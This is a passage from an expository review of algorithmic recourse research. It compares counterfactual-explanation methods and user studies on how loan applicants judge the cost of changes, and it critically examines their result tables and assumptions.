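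Wrong assumptions about causes can inflate coverage too. In one test, Li and colleagues deliberately gave most of the weight to a wrong causal graph that made actions look more effective than they were. Their method then found actions for 258 of 500 people, up from 205 with equal weights, but the number whose action worked fell from 162 to 38.

Coverage also depends on which actions researchers treat as impossible rather than very hard. One researcher might put the cost of a degree for a full-time carer at 0.95, and another might call it infinite. If the degree is her only option, only the first would count her as covered. At a cost threshold of 0.6, both would count her as unsatisfied, so the fraction satisfied at a moderate threshold depends less on this judgement than coverage does.

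## Do nearby changes satisfy simulated users with hidden costs?

No public dataset records the cost of changes for real applicants, so Yadav and colleagues tested recourse methods on simulated users. They took profiles from Adult-Income and COMPAS, trained a small neural network to make the decisions, and drew a hidden cost function for each user. Each method had to suggest ten changes per user without seeing the costs, with at most 5,000 queries to the network. A user counted as satisfied if at least one of the ten options had a cost below 1 (FS@1).

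The older methods in the test were DiCE, two variants of FACE, and Ustun and colleagues' Actionable Recourse. FACE-Epsilon links profiles that lie within a fixed distance of each other, while FACE-kNN links each profile to its nearest neighbours. The new methods, COLS and P-COLS, search for the list with the lowest Expected Minimum Cost (EMC), estimated from 1,000 sampled cost functions. The tables give averages over five runs. Proximity is one minus the average distance, as a percentage, so a higher figure means closer suggestions.

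On Adult-Income, the results were:

| Method | Satisfied (FS@1) | Coverage | Average cost | Proximity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.47% | 8.32% | 1.37 | 65.80 | 97.90% |
| FACE-Epsilon | 15.23% | 22.60% | 0.76 | 92.22 | 100% |
| FACE-kNN | 25.30% | 35.00% | 0.74 | 89.07 | 100% |
| Actionable Recourse | 49.93% | 56.85% | 0.55 | 74.68 | 78.67% |
| COLS | 72.57% | 76.07% | 0.38 | 80.22 | 97.15% |
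| P-COLS | 75.82% | 79.20% | 0.40 | 81.67 | 94.78% |

On COMPAS, they were:

| Method | Satisfied (FS@1) | Coverage | Average cost | Proximity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.54 | 65.00 | 98.90% |
| FACE-Epsilon | 12.20% | 12.20% | 0.29 | 94.20 | 100% |
| FACE-kNN | 12.20% | 12.20% | 0.29 | 94.10 | 100% |
| Actionable Recourse | 65.80% | 66.60% | 0.40 | 80.53 | 44.23% |
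| COLS | 82.23% | 82.23% | 0.24 | 77.82 | 95.48% |
| P-COLS | 83.73% | 83.73% | 0.24 | 78.48 | 92.78% |

FACE-Epsilon made the closest suggestions on both datasets but satisfied fewer than one user in six. P-COLS satisfied at least three in four with more distant suggestions.

On Adult-Income, the share of users satisfied was 22.64 percentage points higher with COLS than with Actionable Recourse, the best of the older methods, and 25.89 points higher with P-COLS. On COMPAS, the gains were 16.43 and 17.93 points. In *INSPIRE*, the journal version, Yadav and colleagues give the best result as "up to 25.9% more users", which is also a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, P-COLS satisfied about 52% more users than Actionable Recourse.

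The five runs gave almost identical results, but they all used the same users, hidden costs and network. This agreement shows that the searches are stable, but not how much the results would change with a different set of users.

### Why the closest suggestions failed

DiCE's poor result is weak evidence about whether nearby changes satisfy users, because its suggestions were the furthest away in both tables. On Adult-Income, it changed about 53% of the 12 features, or roughly six per suggestion. Changing that many features often makes a suggestion impossible in this simulation, because each user can edit only a random subset of the features and a single forbidden change rules out the whole suggestion. If every subset is equally likely, a user can make a given one-feature change half the time, a three-feature change one time in eight and a six-feature change one time in 64.

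FACE tests nearness most directly, and the number of features it changed doesn't explain its poor results. On Adult-Income, FACE-Epsilon and Actionable Recourse both changed about three features per suggestion, yet FACE-Epsilon satisfied less than a third as many users, probably because it changed the wrong features. FACE suggests the profiles of other people in the data, who may differ from the user in age or race. In a later test, *HARE* (Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues, 2025) found that FACE's suggestions for Adult-Income changed an average of two features that the paper classed as immutable. FACE's design allows such changes to be ruled out, and a version that did so might have satisfied many more users.

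FACE's ten options were also nearly alike. FACE-Epsilon scored 4.75 out of 100 for diversity on Adult-Income, against 25.77 for COLS, so a user who couldn't carry out one of its options probably couldn't carry out the others. On COMPAS, a simple random search satisfied 29.95% of users, more than twice as many as FACE, although its suggestions were much further from users' current profiles.

Someone who favours distance as a measure could reasonably ask for a comparison with a method that finds the nearest accepted profiles, leaves immutable features unchanged and avoids listing near-duplicates. None of the older methods in the tables does all three. The comparison also leaves out Wachter's method, the standard way to minimise distance.

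### Whom the average cost leaves out

Average cost includes only users who have a possible option. On COMPAS, it seems to favour nearby changes, at 0.29 for FACE against 0.40 for Actionable Recourse, but it covers only 12.20% of users for FACE and 66.60% for Actionable Recourse. In another test on COMPAS, DiCE had a coverage of zero, so Yadav and colleagues left its average cost blank.

Assigning a fixed cost above about 0.42 to everyone without an option reverses the order. At a cost of 1, the averages would be 0.91 for FACE, 0.60 for Actionable Recourse and 0.36 for P-COLS.

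The satisfaction figures have a different weakness, which is their generous threshold of 1. On COMPAS, FS@1 equals coverage for every method in the table except Actionable Recourse, where they differ by less than a point. The COMPAS results therefore show which methods find changes that users can make, but very little about how hard those changes are.

### The trouble with Actionable Recourse

Actionable Recourse, the closest rival to COLS, had a validity of only 44.23% on COMPAS, perhaps partly because Ustun and colleagues designed it for linear classifiers and this test used a neural network. The formula for validity is also stricter than usual. It counts only distinct accepted profiles, so a list of five accepted profiles that each appear twice would score 50%. COMPAS has only seven features, and Yadav and colleagues had reduced every categorical one to two values, so the method may have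 run out of distinct profiles to suggest.

This could affect the comparison in either direction. A method with fewer usable options has fewer chances to satisfy a user, which would put Actionable Recourse at a disadvantage. But the definition of a user's lowest cost doesn't exclude options that the model rejects. If the evaluation followed that definition literally, some of the 65.80% of users counted as satisfied may owe that to changes that wouldn't have got them accepted, and leaving them out would widen the gap.

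Yadav and colleagues did repeat the test with logistic regression, a linear model that should suit Actionable Recourse better. They also trained the same neural network again from a different random starting point. The table gives the share of satisfied users:

| Model | Adult-Income: Actionable Recourse | Adult-Income: P-COLS | COMPAS: Actionable Recourse | COMPAS: P-COLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
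| Original network | 49.93% | 75.82% | 65.80% | 83.73% |
| Retrained network | 46.55% | 75.76% | 56.24% | 78.32% |
| Logistic regression | 44.40% | 69.17% | 74.32% | 89.25% |

P-COLS led in all six comparisons, by between 14.93 and 29.21 points. Its lead was only three points smaller on COMPAS and about one point smaller on Adult-Income with the linear model, so using a neural network explains little of the gap. Actionable Recourse's validity on COMPAS was still only 53.66% with the linear model, so repeated or missing options are a more likely cause than failed predictions.

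The available code for Actionable Recourse could handle only two-value categories, so every method had to work with simplified data, which may also have made the comparison unfair. When Yadav and colleagues restored the original categories, DiCE satisfied 14.86% of users on COMPAS instead of 0.40%, and 6.28% on Adult-Income instead of 2.47%. P-COLS satisfied 70.86% and 70.03%. The simplified data had clearly hurt DiCE on COMPAS, but not enough to explain its gap with P-COLS.

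### A search for nearness that did not find it

COLS differs from the older methods in its objective and its search procedure. To separate the effects of the two, Yadav and colleagues ran one basic local search with several objectives, then ran COLS for comparison. Higher sparsity here means fewer changed features.

| Objective | Search | Satisfied (FS@1) | Coverage | Proximity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
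| Diversity | Basic | 0.0% | 7.6% | 50.8 | 35.6 |
| Sparsity | Basic | 10.1% | 29.0% | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| Proximity | Basic | 9.7% | 27.0% | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| EMC | Basic | 49.8% | 59.1% | 73.3 | 67.5 |
| EMC | COLS | 68.8% | 72.6% | 77.5 | 73.5 |

Replacing proximity with EMC as the objective satisfied 40 more users in every hundred, and the better search procedure satisfied another 19. Yadav and colleagues conclude that any objective other than EMC is worse for users.

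But the search for proximity found more distant profiles than the same search did when it was looking for low EMC, with proximity scores of 67.5 and 73.3 respectively. The search for sparsity also did worse on its own measure, scoring 55.8 against 67.5 for the EMC search. FACE-Epsilon's proximity scores were above 92 on both datasets in the main test, so there were much closer accepted profiles to find. The experiment compares EMC with an unsuccessful attempt to minimise distance, and it can't show what a successful one would have achieved.

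In this table, user satisfaction was generally higher where suggestions were closer. In the main results for Adult-Income, Actionable Recourse, COLS and P-COLS also rank in the same order on proximity and satisfaction, if FACE and the weaker methods are left out. Yadav and colleagues notice the pattern and say closeness emerges from satisfying more users, but a supporter of distance could argue that closeness is what satisfies them. These simulated users provide little support for either reading, because the researchers wrote the cost formula so that costs rise with the size of a change.

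The result for diversity is more convincing, since the search for diverse options achieved the highest diversity in the experiment (53.3) and still satisfied none of the simulated users. Offering diverse options isn't enough if each one changes many features.

### Costs from the same formula

The same random procedure generated the simulated users' hidden costs and the 1,000 cost functions that COLS used to build its lists. COLS therefore had accurate information about the population's costs, though not about any individual's. DiCE and FACE did not have this information, and a real lender would not have it either.

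Two of the users Yadav and colleagues describe illustrate what the test can count as satisfaction. One is a 24-year-old man who can change only his occupation and his capital loss, which is money lost on investments. Becoming a manager has a cost of 0.378 for him, while raising his capital loss from 0 to 1 on the dataset's scale has a cost of 0.009. The other is a 45-year-old woman who works 32 hours a week. Her lowest-cost option, at 0.071, is also to raise her capital loss. Another suggestion, working 70 hours a week, has a cost of 0.695, and the test would have counted her as satisfied even if that had been her only option.

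Few real applicants would welcome advice to lose money or more than double their working hours. The simulation counts both suggestions as successes because the formula depends only on which features a user can edit and how far each one moves.

Yadav and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism and tested what happens when their assumptions about users are wrong. In one test, they varied how much users judge effort by steps rather than by percentile rank, setting this mixture separately for the sampled and the hidden cost functions in increments of 0.2. When the sampled functions used only percentile rank and the hidden ones used only steps, the method still satisfied almost the same share of users, and the same was true in reverse.

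This answers the objection that the method depends on guessing the right mixture. But the test is easy to pass, because the mixture affects only the size of finite costs. An option that changes one editable feature costs no more than 1 under either way of thinking, so a different mixture will rarely raise its cost above the threshold. A threshold of 0.3 would have been more demanding.

In a second test, Yadav and colleagues changed which features users could edit. They created 500 sets of editable features and measured each set's distance from the most similar set among the sampled users. Satisfaction fell slightly as this distance grew, by about three points in total, and then levelled off.

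The distances can't have been very large. Adult-Income has 12 features, so there are at most 4,096 possible sets. If all of them are equally likely, about 96% will either be among 1,000 random draws or differ from a drawn set by only one feature. The figure is higher if some features are immutable. The test therefore shows that the method works well when it hasn't sampled a user's exact set.

This measure misses a more serious kind of error, in which real applicants are less flexible than the simulated users. Under the same assumption, a typical sampled user can edit about half of the changeable features. If most real applicants could change only one or two, the sample would still contain someone similar to each of them, so the measure would show little difference between the two populations. Yet a method whose recommendations mainly suit flexible users might help far fewer of these applicants.

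### Short lists and small samples

To test whether the method needs too many options or too much computing, Yadav and colleagues varied the length of the list from one option to 30 for 100 users from Adult-Income. Between three and ten options were enough to come close to the best result. With lists of one, two or three options, COLS and P-COLS also satisfied clearly more users than the other methods did.

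When each method suggests only one change, it can't use a varied list to cater for different kinds of user, so any remaining advantage must come from choosing a change that suits many people. This weakens the objection that COLS wins only because it makes better use of ten options, while FACE wastes them on near-duplicates.

Sampling 20 cost functions gave nearly the same user satisfaction as sampling 1,000. With 500 queries to the model instead of 5,000, the method still satisfied about 70% of users, and gains from adding queries began to level off at around 1,000. Extra queries helped DiCE very little.

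These checks address practical objections about long lists and slow searches, but they don't make the invented costs more realistic. The success with 20 samples may even mean that the simulated population is rather simple. Real applicants could have obstacles that a sample of 20 people would miss.

P-COLS left 20.80% of Adult-Income users without a possible option, but the results don't show how many of them a better method could have helped. Some may have had no way to be accepted at all. The researchers knew each user's hidden costs, so they could have checked by searching directly for each person's best option.

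### Asking simulated users to choose

Kancheti and colleagues tested a different response to hidden costs. Instead of preparing a list for many possible users, their method, HARE, asks each person to compare options. It works as follows:

1. An existing method, such as Wachter's, supplies an accepted profile to start from.
2. The program generates varied alternatives around it, using gradients to push them apart while keeping them acceptable to the model.
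3. It moves each alternative back towards the person's present profile until the model only just accepts it.
4. The person compares the alternatives in pairs and keeps the one she prefers each time. The winner can become the starting point for another round.

The person sees complete profiles and can consider how the changes fit together. She doesn't have to score individual features, which Kancheti and colleagues consider hard to do reliably. In the main tests, the program asked her 30 questions, either in one round or in five rounds of six.

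Kancheti and colleagues combined HARE with six existing methods and two types of model. They tested it by simulating the answers of 150 people from each of three datasets (Adult-Income, COMPAS and GiveMeSomeCredit). For each person, they picked an ideal profile at random from those on the decision boundary that the person was allowed to reach. The simulated answers depended on how well each option matched this ideal. They placed the ideals at three distances from the person, which they called near, intermediate and far.

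The table gives the average distance between the final suggestion and the ideal on Adult-Income, for a neural network with Wachter's method as the starting point. Lower is better.

| Position of the ideal | Wachter's method alone | HARE, one round | HARE, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Intermediate | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Far | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The direction of the advice improved even more. Kancheti and colleagues measured the angle between the suggested change and the ideal one on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. For far ideals, five rounds of questions reduced it from 0.87 to 0.08. The person was advised to change the right things, but not by the amounts she wanted. The suggestion was still 0.58 from her ideal, so the questions had closed only 38% of the original gap.

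The gains were smaller on the credit data, where five rounds reduced the distance to a far ideal from 1.07 to 0.90. As a control, Kancheti and colleagues generated the same kind of alternatives but picked one at random instead of using the person's answers. On Adult-Income, this gave a distance of 1.01, worse than Wachter's method alone, so the improvement came from the answers.

The preferred suggestions were often far from the nearest ones. For people with far ideals on Adult-Income, Wachter's method changed profiles by an average distance of 0.02, while HARE with five rounds changed them by 0.25. Kancheti and colleagues take this as evidence that the profiles people prefer aren't necessarily the closest, and that plain distance is a poor measure of effort.

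The simulation can't support such a general conclusion, because the researchers chose the ideals in advance, and even the near ideals were several times as far from the person as she needed to go. Wachter's suggestions were 0.02 from the person and 0.18 from the near ideal, so that ideal must have been about 0.16 or more from the person on average. The test on this dataset also had no group of people who simply wanted the smallest change that would work, whom Wachter's method would have served well.

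Random ideals can also be strange. One simulated person is 54, works 35 hours a week and has no investment income. Her ideal is to work two hours a week, make $17,184 in capital gains and lose $4,248 on other investments. Wachter's method suggested 41.7 hours and gains of $6,908. HARE suggested 20.5 hours, gains of $12,537 and losses of $1,021. This is closer to her ideal but hardly easier for someone with no investment income, and the simulation doesn't account for where the money would come from.

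With HARE, a few comparisons can reveal a lot about a hidden preference when the answers are consistent. In the one-round version on Adult-Income, ten questions brought the suggestion as close to a far ideal as 30 did (0.69 for both). However, the simulated users never misjudged an option or changed their minds, and Kancheti and colleagues warn that burdensome questions can lead real users to answer wrongly. They also didn't compare HARE with COLS, so a lender can't tell from their results whether ten questions would help an applicant more than ten well-chosen options.

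## Do real people prefer the nearest change?

The simulated users' preferences came from formulas that researchers wrote, so a better test is to ask people. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, surveyed 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Each participant imagined applying for one, was refused, and rated five suggested sets of changes to their own profile. Participants were most willing to act on the smallest changes, but they didn't find small changes any more convincing as explanations of the refusal.

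### A staged refusal

The imaginary loan was worth a third of the participant's annual income. A hidden rule blocked any loan worth more than a quarter of that income, so nobody could succeed. Participants submitted 16 facts about themselves, including their education, job title, working hours and whether they used LinkedIn, and then waited two weeks for the result.

Tominaga and colleagues built the suggestions from 4,057 profiles they had collected in advance. For each participant, they looked for people who earned at least a third more, because the rule would have accepted those people for the same loan. From these people, they picked the one who differed in the fewest features, the one at the shortest distance and three others at random. Each suggestion listed what the participant would have to change to match one of them.

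Participants used a seven-point scale to answer two questions about each suggestion. The first was whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal, which Tominaga and colleagues call acceptance. The second was whether they would carry it out to get the loan. The researchers dropped 72 of the 1,810 ratings because the participant couldn't make one of the suggested changes, leaving 1,738.

| Question | As more features change | As the distance grows |
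|---|---|---|
| Is it a reasonable explanation? | No detectable difference (p = 1.00) | No detectable difference (p = 0.347) |
| Would you carry it out? | Falls at first, then flat (p < 0.001) | Falls at first, then flat (p < 0.001) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no relationship, so only the second row is evidence of a relationship.

Some participants found small changes hard to believe. One suggestion implied that a participant didn't get the loan because they had a junior college education instead of a university degree. The participant asked "That's it?" and rated the explanation 2 out of 7. Another participant received a list of ten changes, including rising from ordinary employee to company president. This person wrote "The career is too different" and rated the explanation 7.

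These ratings don't show that people would turn down small changes, because someone can find an explanation reasonable without intending to do what it suggests, such as becoming a company president. The sceptics also had good reason for their doubts. Every refusal was based on income, which Tominaga and colleagues left out of the profiles so that the suggestions wouldn't all be to earn more. A participant who followed advice to telework a little more would still have failed under this hidden rule, whereas a company president would probably earn enough to pass. The first question is therefore weak evidence of how people judge small changes that would reverse a decision.

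The second question is closer to what a lender needs to know, and the answers partly support using distance. Most recourse methods look for small changes, and participants cared about size in this range. One participant would work longer hours "in a heartbeat" if nothing else had to change. Another, faced with 11 changes, wrote, "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan."

Once the distance passed a certain point, increasing it further did not make people less willing to follow a plan. Perhaps seven changes are already too many, so three more make little difference. Tominaga and colleagues recommend a firm upper limit on distance, which fits this pattern better than a score that keeps getting worse as distance grows.

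The scaling may also have weakened the relationship. The distance measure divides the change in each ordered feature by that feature's range and counts any change of category as 1. Opening a LinkedIn account therefore counts as much as rising through all ten job grades to president, and about nine times as much as a single promotion. But willingness also levelled off when the researchers counted only the number of features changed, so better scaling might not remove the flat stretch.

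Participants called a change impossible in only 4% of the ratings, although some suggestions changed more than ten features. In Yadav and colleagues' simulation, most long lists of changes would have been impossible for the users. The participants may have used "impossible" more strictly than the simulation does, and counted getting a doctorate as possible even if they would never start one. They also risked nothing by saying they could make a change, since the loan was imaginary and nobody had to carry out a plan.

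### Plain distance against fixed weights

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues asked people to choose between two options instead of rating each one. In their pilot, 20 online workers each considered 20 rejected loan applications and, for each application, picked the more acceptable of two changes that would lead to approval. The researchers invented the applicants, whose profiles contained only income, credit score, type of employment, education and loan amount.

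The choices matched proximity in 63.81% of cases and sparsity in 69.51%. Choudhury and colleagues treat both figures as evidence that these measures fail to capture what people want. They also tried a weighted distance, setting the weights themselves to reflect how hard each feature is to change, but the choices matched it in only 36.29% of cases.

The figures for plain and weighted distance add up to almost exactly 100% because the researchers chose pairs in which one option was closer by plain distance and the other by weighted distance. Each choice that matched one measure therefore went against the other, and someone choosing at random would have matched each measure half the time. Participants in the pilot chose the option closer by plain distance nearly twice as often as the option closer by weighted distance, which reflected the researchers' own idea of effort.

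This design also excluded the easiest cases for distance. If one option required an extra $500 of income and the other an extra $5,000, most people would presumably choose the first. Both measures would favour it too, so the researchers would have discarded the pair. Across all possible pairs, plain distance might therefore match people's choices more often than 63.81% of the time.

The workers' comments suggest why the fixed weights did badly. One worker would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less. Another ranked borrowing less as the easiest of the five changes and further education as the hardest. A third ranked borrowing less as the hardest and education as the second easiest, so no single set of weights can suit both the second and third workers.

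### Weights from each person's own choices

Choudhury and colleagues then interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, each person chose between two options in 25 imaginary credit refusals. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for each feature, reflecting how hard that person found it to change. In the second interview, they presented up to 15 new pairs, in which one option was closer by plain distance and the other was closer by the person's own weights.

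| Source of the weights | People | Choices that matched the weighted distance, not the plain one |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' judgement | 20 | 36.29% |
| Rankings taken from the pilot | 41 | 40% to 60% for most people |
| Each person's own earlier choices | 41 | 80.2% |

People chose the option that was closer by plain distance about 64% of the time when the alternative used the researchers' weights, but only about 20% of the time when it used personal weights. How often people prefer the closer option in such a test therefore depends heavily on the alternative. With personal weights, 31 of the 41 people chose the weighted option at least 70% of the time, and only two chose the option closer by plain distance more than half the time.

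This is good evidence that people differ in what they find hard, and that their choices are consistent enough to predict later ones. It is weaker evidence against measuring distance at all, because the personal score is still a distance. It adds up the same changes and differs only in how much weight each feature gets. Mothilal and colleagues had already suggested letting users set such weights.

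The interviews showed that people have limits, which a weighted sum misses. The interviewer took an option that the person had chosen and gradually made the change larger until the person switched to the other option or rejected both. Everyone had such a limit. One person ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Another couldn't raise her income by more than 20% without changing jobs. A lender could use the positions of these limits, since a change just beyond one may be far less acceptable than a change just below it. Their existence is unsurprising, because almost anyone will eventually refuse if an interviewer keeps asking for more. The cost functions of Yadav and colleagues can represent a limit by assigning an infinite cost to changes beyond it, but a simple weighted distance can't.

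People showed almost no preference for round numbers. When one option gave an exact figure, such as an income of $5,766.01, and the other rounded it to $5,800, they chose the rounded one in 50.64% of cases. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient change can therefore give exact targets without making its recommendations much less appealing.

Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and weights in a model of how people choose. The model discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then predicts that she will take the remaining option with the lowest weighted distance. They report an accuracy of 84.4% (27 of 32 predictions). Only these 32 of the 369 scenarios they considered had two options within the person's limits, so the figure tests the weights but not the limits. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%.

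The researchers developed the model from the same interviews and acknowledge that its accuracy may partly reflect overfitting, where a model fits these particular answers better than it would fit new ones. They also call the result a 34% improvement over existing measures such as proximity, but the figure for proximity comes from the pilot, which used different people and different pairs. The 80.2% result is more reliable because it is based on up to 615 choices that people made after the researchers had estimated their weights. Even so, the participants came mainly from student mailing lists and personal contacts, and none had a real loan at stake.

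### Judges who received their preferences

Yadav and colleagues also asked people to judge suggestions from COLS, but told them which preferences to use. Three undergraduate research assistants acted as 100 simulated users from the Adult-Income dataset. For each user, they read a profile and scores for how willing that user was to change each feature, then compared suggestions from COLS and Actionable Recourse without knowing which method had produced each one.

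Taking the majority view for each user, the assistants preferred COLS in 57% of cases and Actionable Recourse in 25%, with no preference in the other 18%. Their agreement was close, at 0.74 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The three assistants agreed closely partly because their instructions gave them the same preference scores. These scores described the same kind of invented user that COLS samples when it builds its suggestions. The test is a useful check on the cost formula, since it shows that people who adopt these preferences tend to favour COLS, but it doesn't show that loan applicants have such preferences.

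The assistants, who were trying to take the user's point of view, also said whether each suggestion seemed reasonable. They found 60% of the suggestions from COLS reasonable and 33% of those from Actionable Recourse, so even the better method often made suggestions that seemed unreasonable.

### Reasons for choosing a plan

In *GAM Coach*, Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) let people search for a plan they liked and then asked them to explain their choice. GAM Coach is an interactive website that suggests changes that rejected loan applicants could make. Each of the 41 participants, all online workers, picked a rejected profile they felt comfortable pretending to be. The profiles came from LendingClub, a US lending website.

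The site first offered five standard plans. Participants could say how hard each feature was to change, set a range for it, or limit the number of changes, and then ask for more plans. A typical participant looked at about 15 plans and took less than nine minutes to find a satisfactory one.

The 41 participants chose 63 plans, which changed an average of 2.11 features each. They described their choices with phrases such as "simple and fast" and "easy to do". Twelve had limited the site to changing one or two features. This is some of the clearest support for sparsity from people's own accounts. However, the site searches for the smallest changes and by default alters no more than four features, so participants had few long plans to compare with the short ones.

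Most participants wanted something other than the standard plans. Thirty-three chose plans that reflected preferences they had entered, and only eight chose one of the first five plans. Their preferences also conflicted over the loan amount. Six of the chosen plans came from people who had marked it as "very easy" to change, and nine from people who had marked it as "impossible". The set-up may have encouraged people to personalise their plans, since they watched a tutorial about the controls and had to say why if they didn't use them. But this can't explain why they disagreed about the loan amount.

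Some of their reasons would be hard to capture in any distance. Under one plan, a participant would have got the loan by asking for $13 more. This change is tiny by almost any distance and takes no effort, but the participant rejected it because it "seemed like a bug". Wang and colleagues found that seven of the 41 participants reported strange suggestions of this kind. An applicant who doesn't believe a change will work has little reason to try it, however small it is.

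Participants also liked changes that would help them in other ways. The person who rejected the $13 plan was happy to use less of their available credit, because this was "good for me anyway". In the cost functions of Yadav and colleagues, the lowest possible cost is 0, so a change that someone would welcome even without the loan scores no better than one that makes no difference to them.

### Plans that had to work

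None of the studies reviewed here followed people who received advice after a real refusal and then acted on it. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) came closest by checking whether the plans people made would succeed.

The participants acted as career counsellors for invented students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's CV listed four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. The counsellor could recommend up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star. The student needed to be accepted on the next attempt, and soon, because she was struggling to pay her rent. Counsellors earned a small bonus for each successful plan, and a larger one if the student could reapply earlier.

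In the first experiment, with 100 people, the employer gave the counsellors either the nearest profile that its model would accept or a list of the three most important skills in order, similar to the reasons that US lenders give for a refusal. Neither kind of feedback took account of the course timetable. The student could reach the nearest profile in two semesters on some timetables but needed three on others, although a different choice of courses would have worked in two.

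Both kinds of feedback led to about the same rate of success, 78.5% with the nearest profile and 77.2% with the list of skills. The difference was in how long the successful plans took. A third experiment, with 102 people, offered two accepted profiles instead of one:

| Advice | Timetable | Semesters with suggested profiles | Semesters with a list of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profile | It fits | 2.00 | 2.08 |
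| One profile | It doesn't fit | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Two profiles | Both fit | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Two profiles | One fits | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Two profiles | Neither fits | 2.95 | 2.36 |

When the nearest profile didn't fit the timetable, most counsellors followed it anyway and missed the quicker route. Counsellors who had only a list of skills were more likely to look for courses the student could take sooner. In the second experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues added bars showing how much each skill mattered, but this didn't help, and plans for the difficult timetables took slightly longer (2.62 semesters against 2.52).

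Offering two profiles raised the success rate to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for the list of skills. It also saved time when one of the two suited the timetable. This supports the idea behind Expected Minimum Cost, that one good option in a set is enough. Having two profiles did not help when neither fitted.

Upadhyay and colleagues designed the difficult timetables so that the nearest profile would be a poor choice. Their results show that good-looking advice can lead people away from a better plan, but they don't show how often this would happen to real applicants. The counsellors were also planning for somebody else. An applicant who has to collect her children at three o'clock might be quicker than a counsellor to reject a plan that conflicts with that.

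Most participants nevertheless preferred the more specific advice. In the first experiment, 74% preferred the nearest profile to the list of skills, and in the third, 75% preferred the two profiles. Many liked having exact targets, which made it easier to choose courses. On the difficult timetables, this advice delayed students by about half a semester on average. The studies of loan applicants recorded only which changes people said they liked or would make, so loan applicants might also prefer advice that doesn't serve them best.

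## Can a person's costs be measured?

Scores such as Expected Minimum Cost and the fraction satisfied are only as accurate as the costs used to calculate them. Yadav and colleagues sampled plausible costs without asking anyone. Other researchers have tried to measure costs by pooling many people's comparisons, by questioning each applicant, or by using a language model's answers in place of people's. Most of these methods rely on judgments of which of two changes is easier, because people struggle to put a number on either. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of address and income. Most people could say which is easier to change, but few could say how many times easier.

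### From comparisons to costs

The Bradley-Terry model turns such answers into numbers. It gives each feature *i* a strength *β*ᵢ and assumes that the chance of someone finding *i* easier to change than *j* is:

P(*i* easier than *j*) = exp(*β*ᵢ) / (exp(*β*ᵢ) + exp(*β*ⱼ))

The cost of feature *i* is then −*β*ᵢ. Suppose 100 people compare working longer hours with earning a degree, and 75 find the longer hours easier. The formula gives 0.75 when the strength for longer hours exceeds the strength for the degree by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the degree has a cost of 0, longer hours have a cost of −1.10.

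People's answers determine only the gap between costs, so 0 for the degree and −1.10 for longer hours fit the answers no better than 2 and 0.90. The choice of scale matters when a method adds costs up. Suppose that borrowing less costs −0.50 on the first scale. Longer hours and a smaller loan together then cost −1.60, less than the degree. Adding 2 to every feature's cost puts the two changes at 2.40 and the degree at 2, so the degree becomes the better advice, and people's answers can't show which scale is right.

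Rawal and Lakkaraju avoid this sum when they compare whole plans. They pair every change in one plan with every change in the other and average the probabilities. In their example, an applicant wants to borrow $12,000. She could ask for $10,000 and wait three years, or she could move from the city to a suburb and raise her income from $2,000 to $3,000. They try two sets of costs, which rank the four changes in the same order:

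| Comparison | First set of costs | Second set of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller loan easier than moving | 10/13 = 0.77 | 10/19 = 0.53 |
| Smaller loan easier than earning more | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Waiting easier than moving | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Waiting easier than earning more | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Average: first plan easier than second | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The first set favours the smaller loan and the wait, while the second favours moving and earning more. Knowing the order of the features is therefore not enough to choose between plans.

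But because the rule averages costs, adding a burden to a plan can, oddly, raise its score. Under the first set of costs, a plan of only waiting three years would score 0.29 against the second plan. Adding the smaller loan raises the score to 0.55, although the applicant would still have to wait and would now get less money. Each feature also has the same cost however much it changes, so borrowing $100 less counts the same as borrowing $10,000 less. Choudhury and colleagues later addressed this by multiplying each feature's weight by the size of the change.

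Rawal and Lakkaraju prefer to show people whole plans rather than single features, because some comparisons of single features make no sense, such as whether race or national origin is easier to change. When someone chooses a plan with *m* changes over one with *n*, the program records *m* × *n* separate statements that one change is easier than another, each with a weight of 1/(*m* × *n*). If an applicant picks the smaller loan and the wait, the program records, with a weight of a quarter, that she finds waiting easier than moving. But she may find moving easier and have chosen the plan only for the smaller loan.

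Over many choices between different combinations, such errors might largely cancel out. In simulations with 20 features and up to six changes per plan, Rawal and Lakkaraju recovered the strengths of single features this way, but they have not proved that it always works. They generated the simulated answers using their own averaging rule. They also drew all the strengths from between 0 and 1, so even the easiest feature would be chosen over the hardest at most 73% of the time. Most people would presumably choose to close a credit card rather than earn a doctorate far more often than that.

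The formula can produce costs without any survey answers. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) applies the model to credit data, using comparisons that the researchers wrote by hand to simulate expert advice. They reasoned that it may be common knowledge that opening a credit card is easier than paying off debt. The resulting costs express the researchers' assumptions as numbers, although they look like measurements.

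### What pooled answers hide

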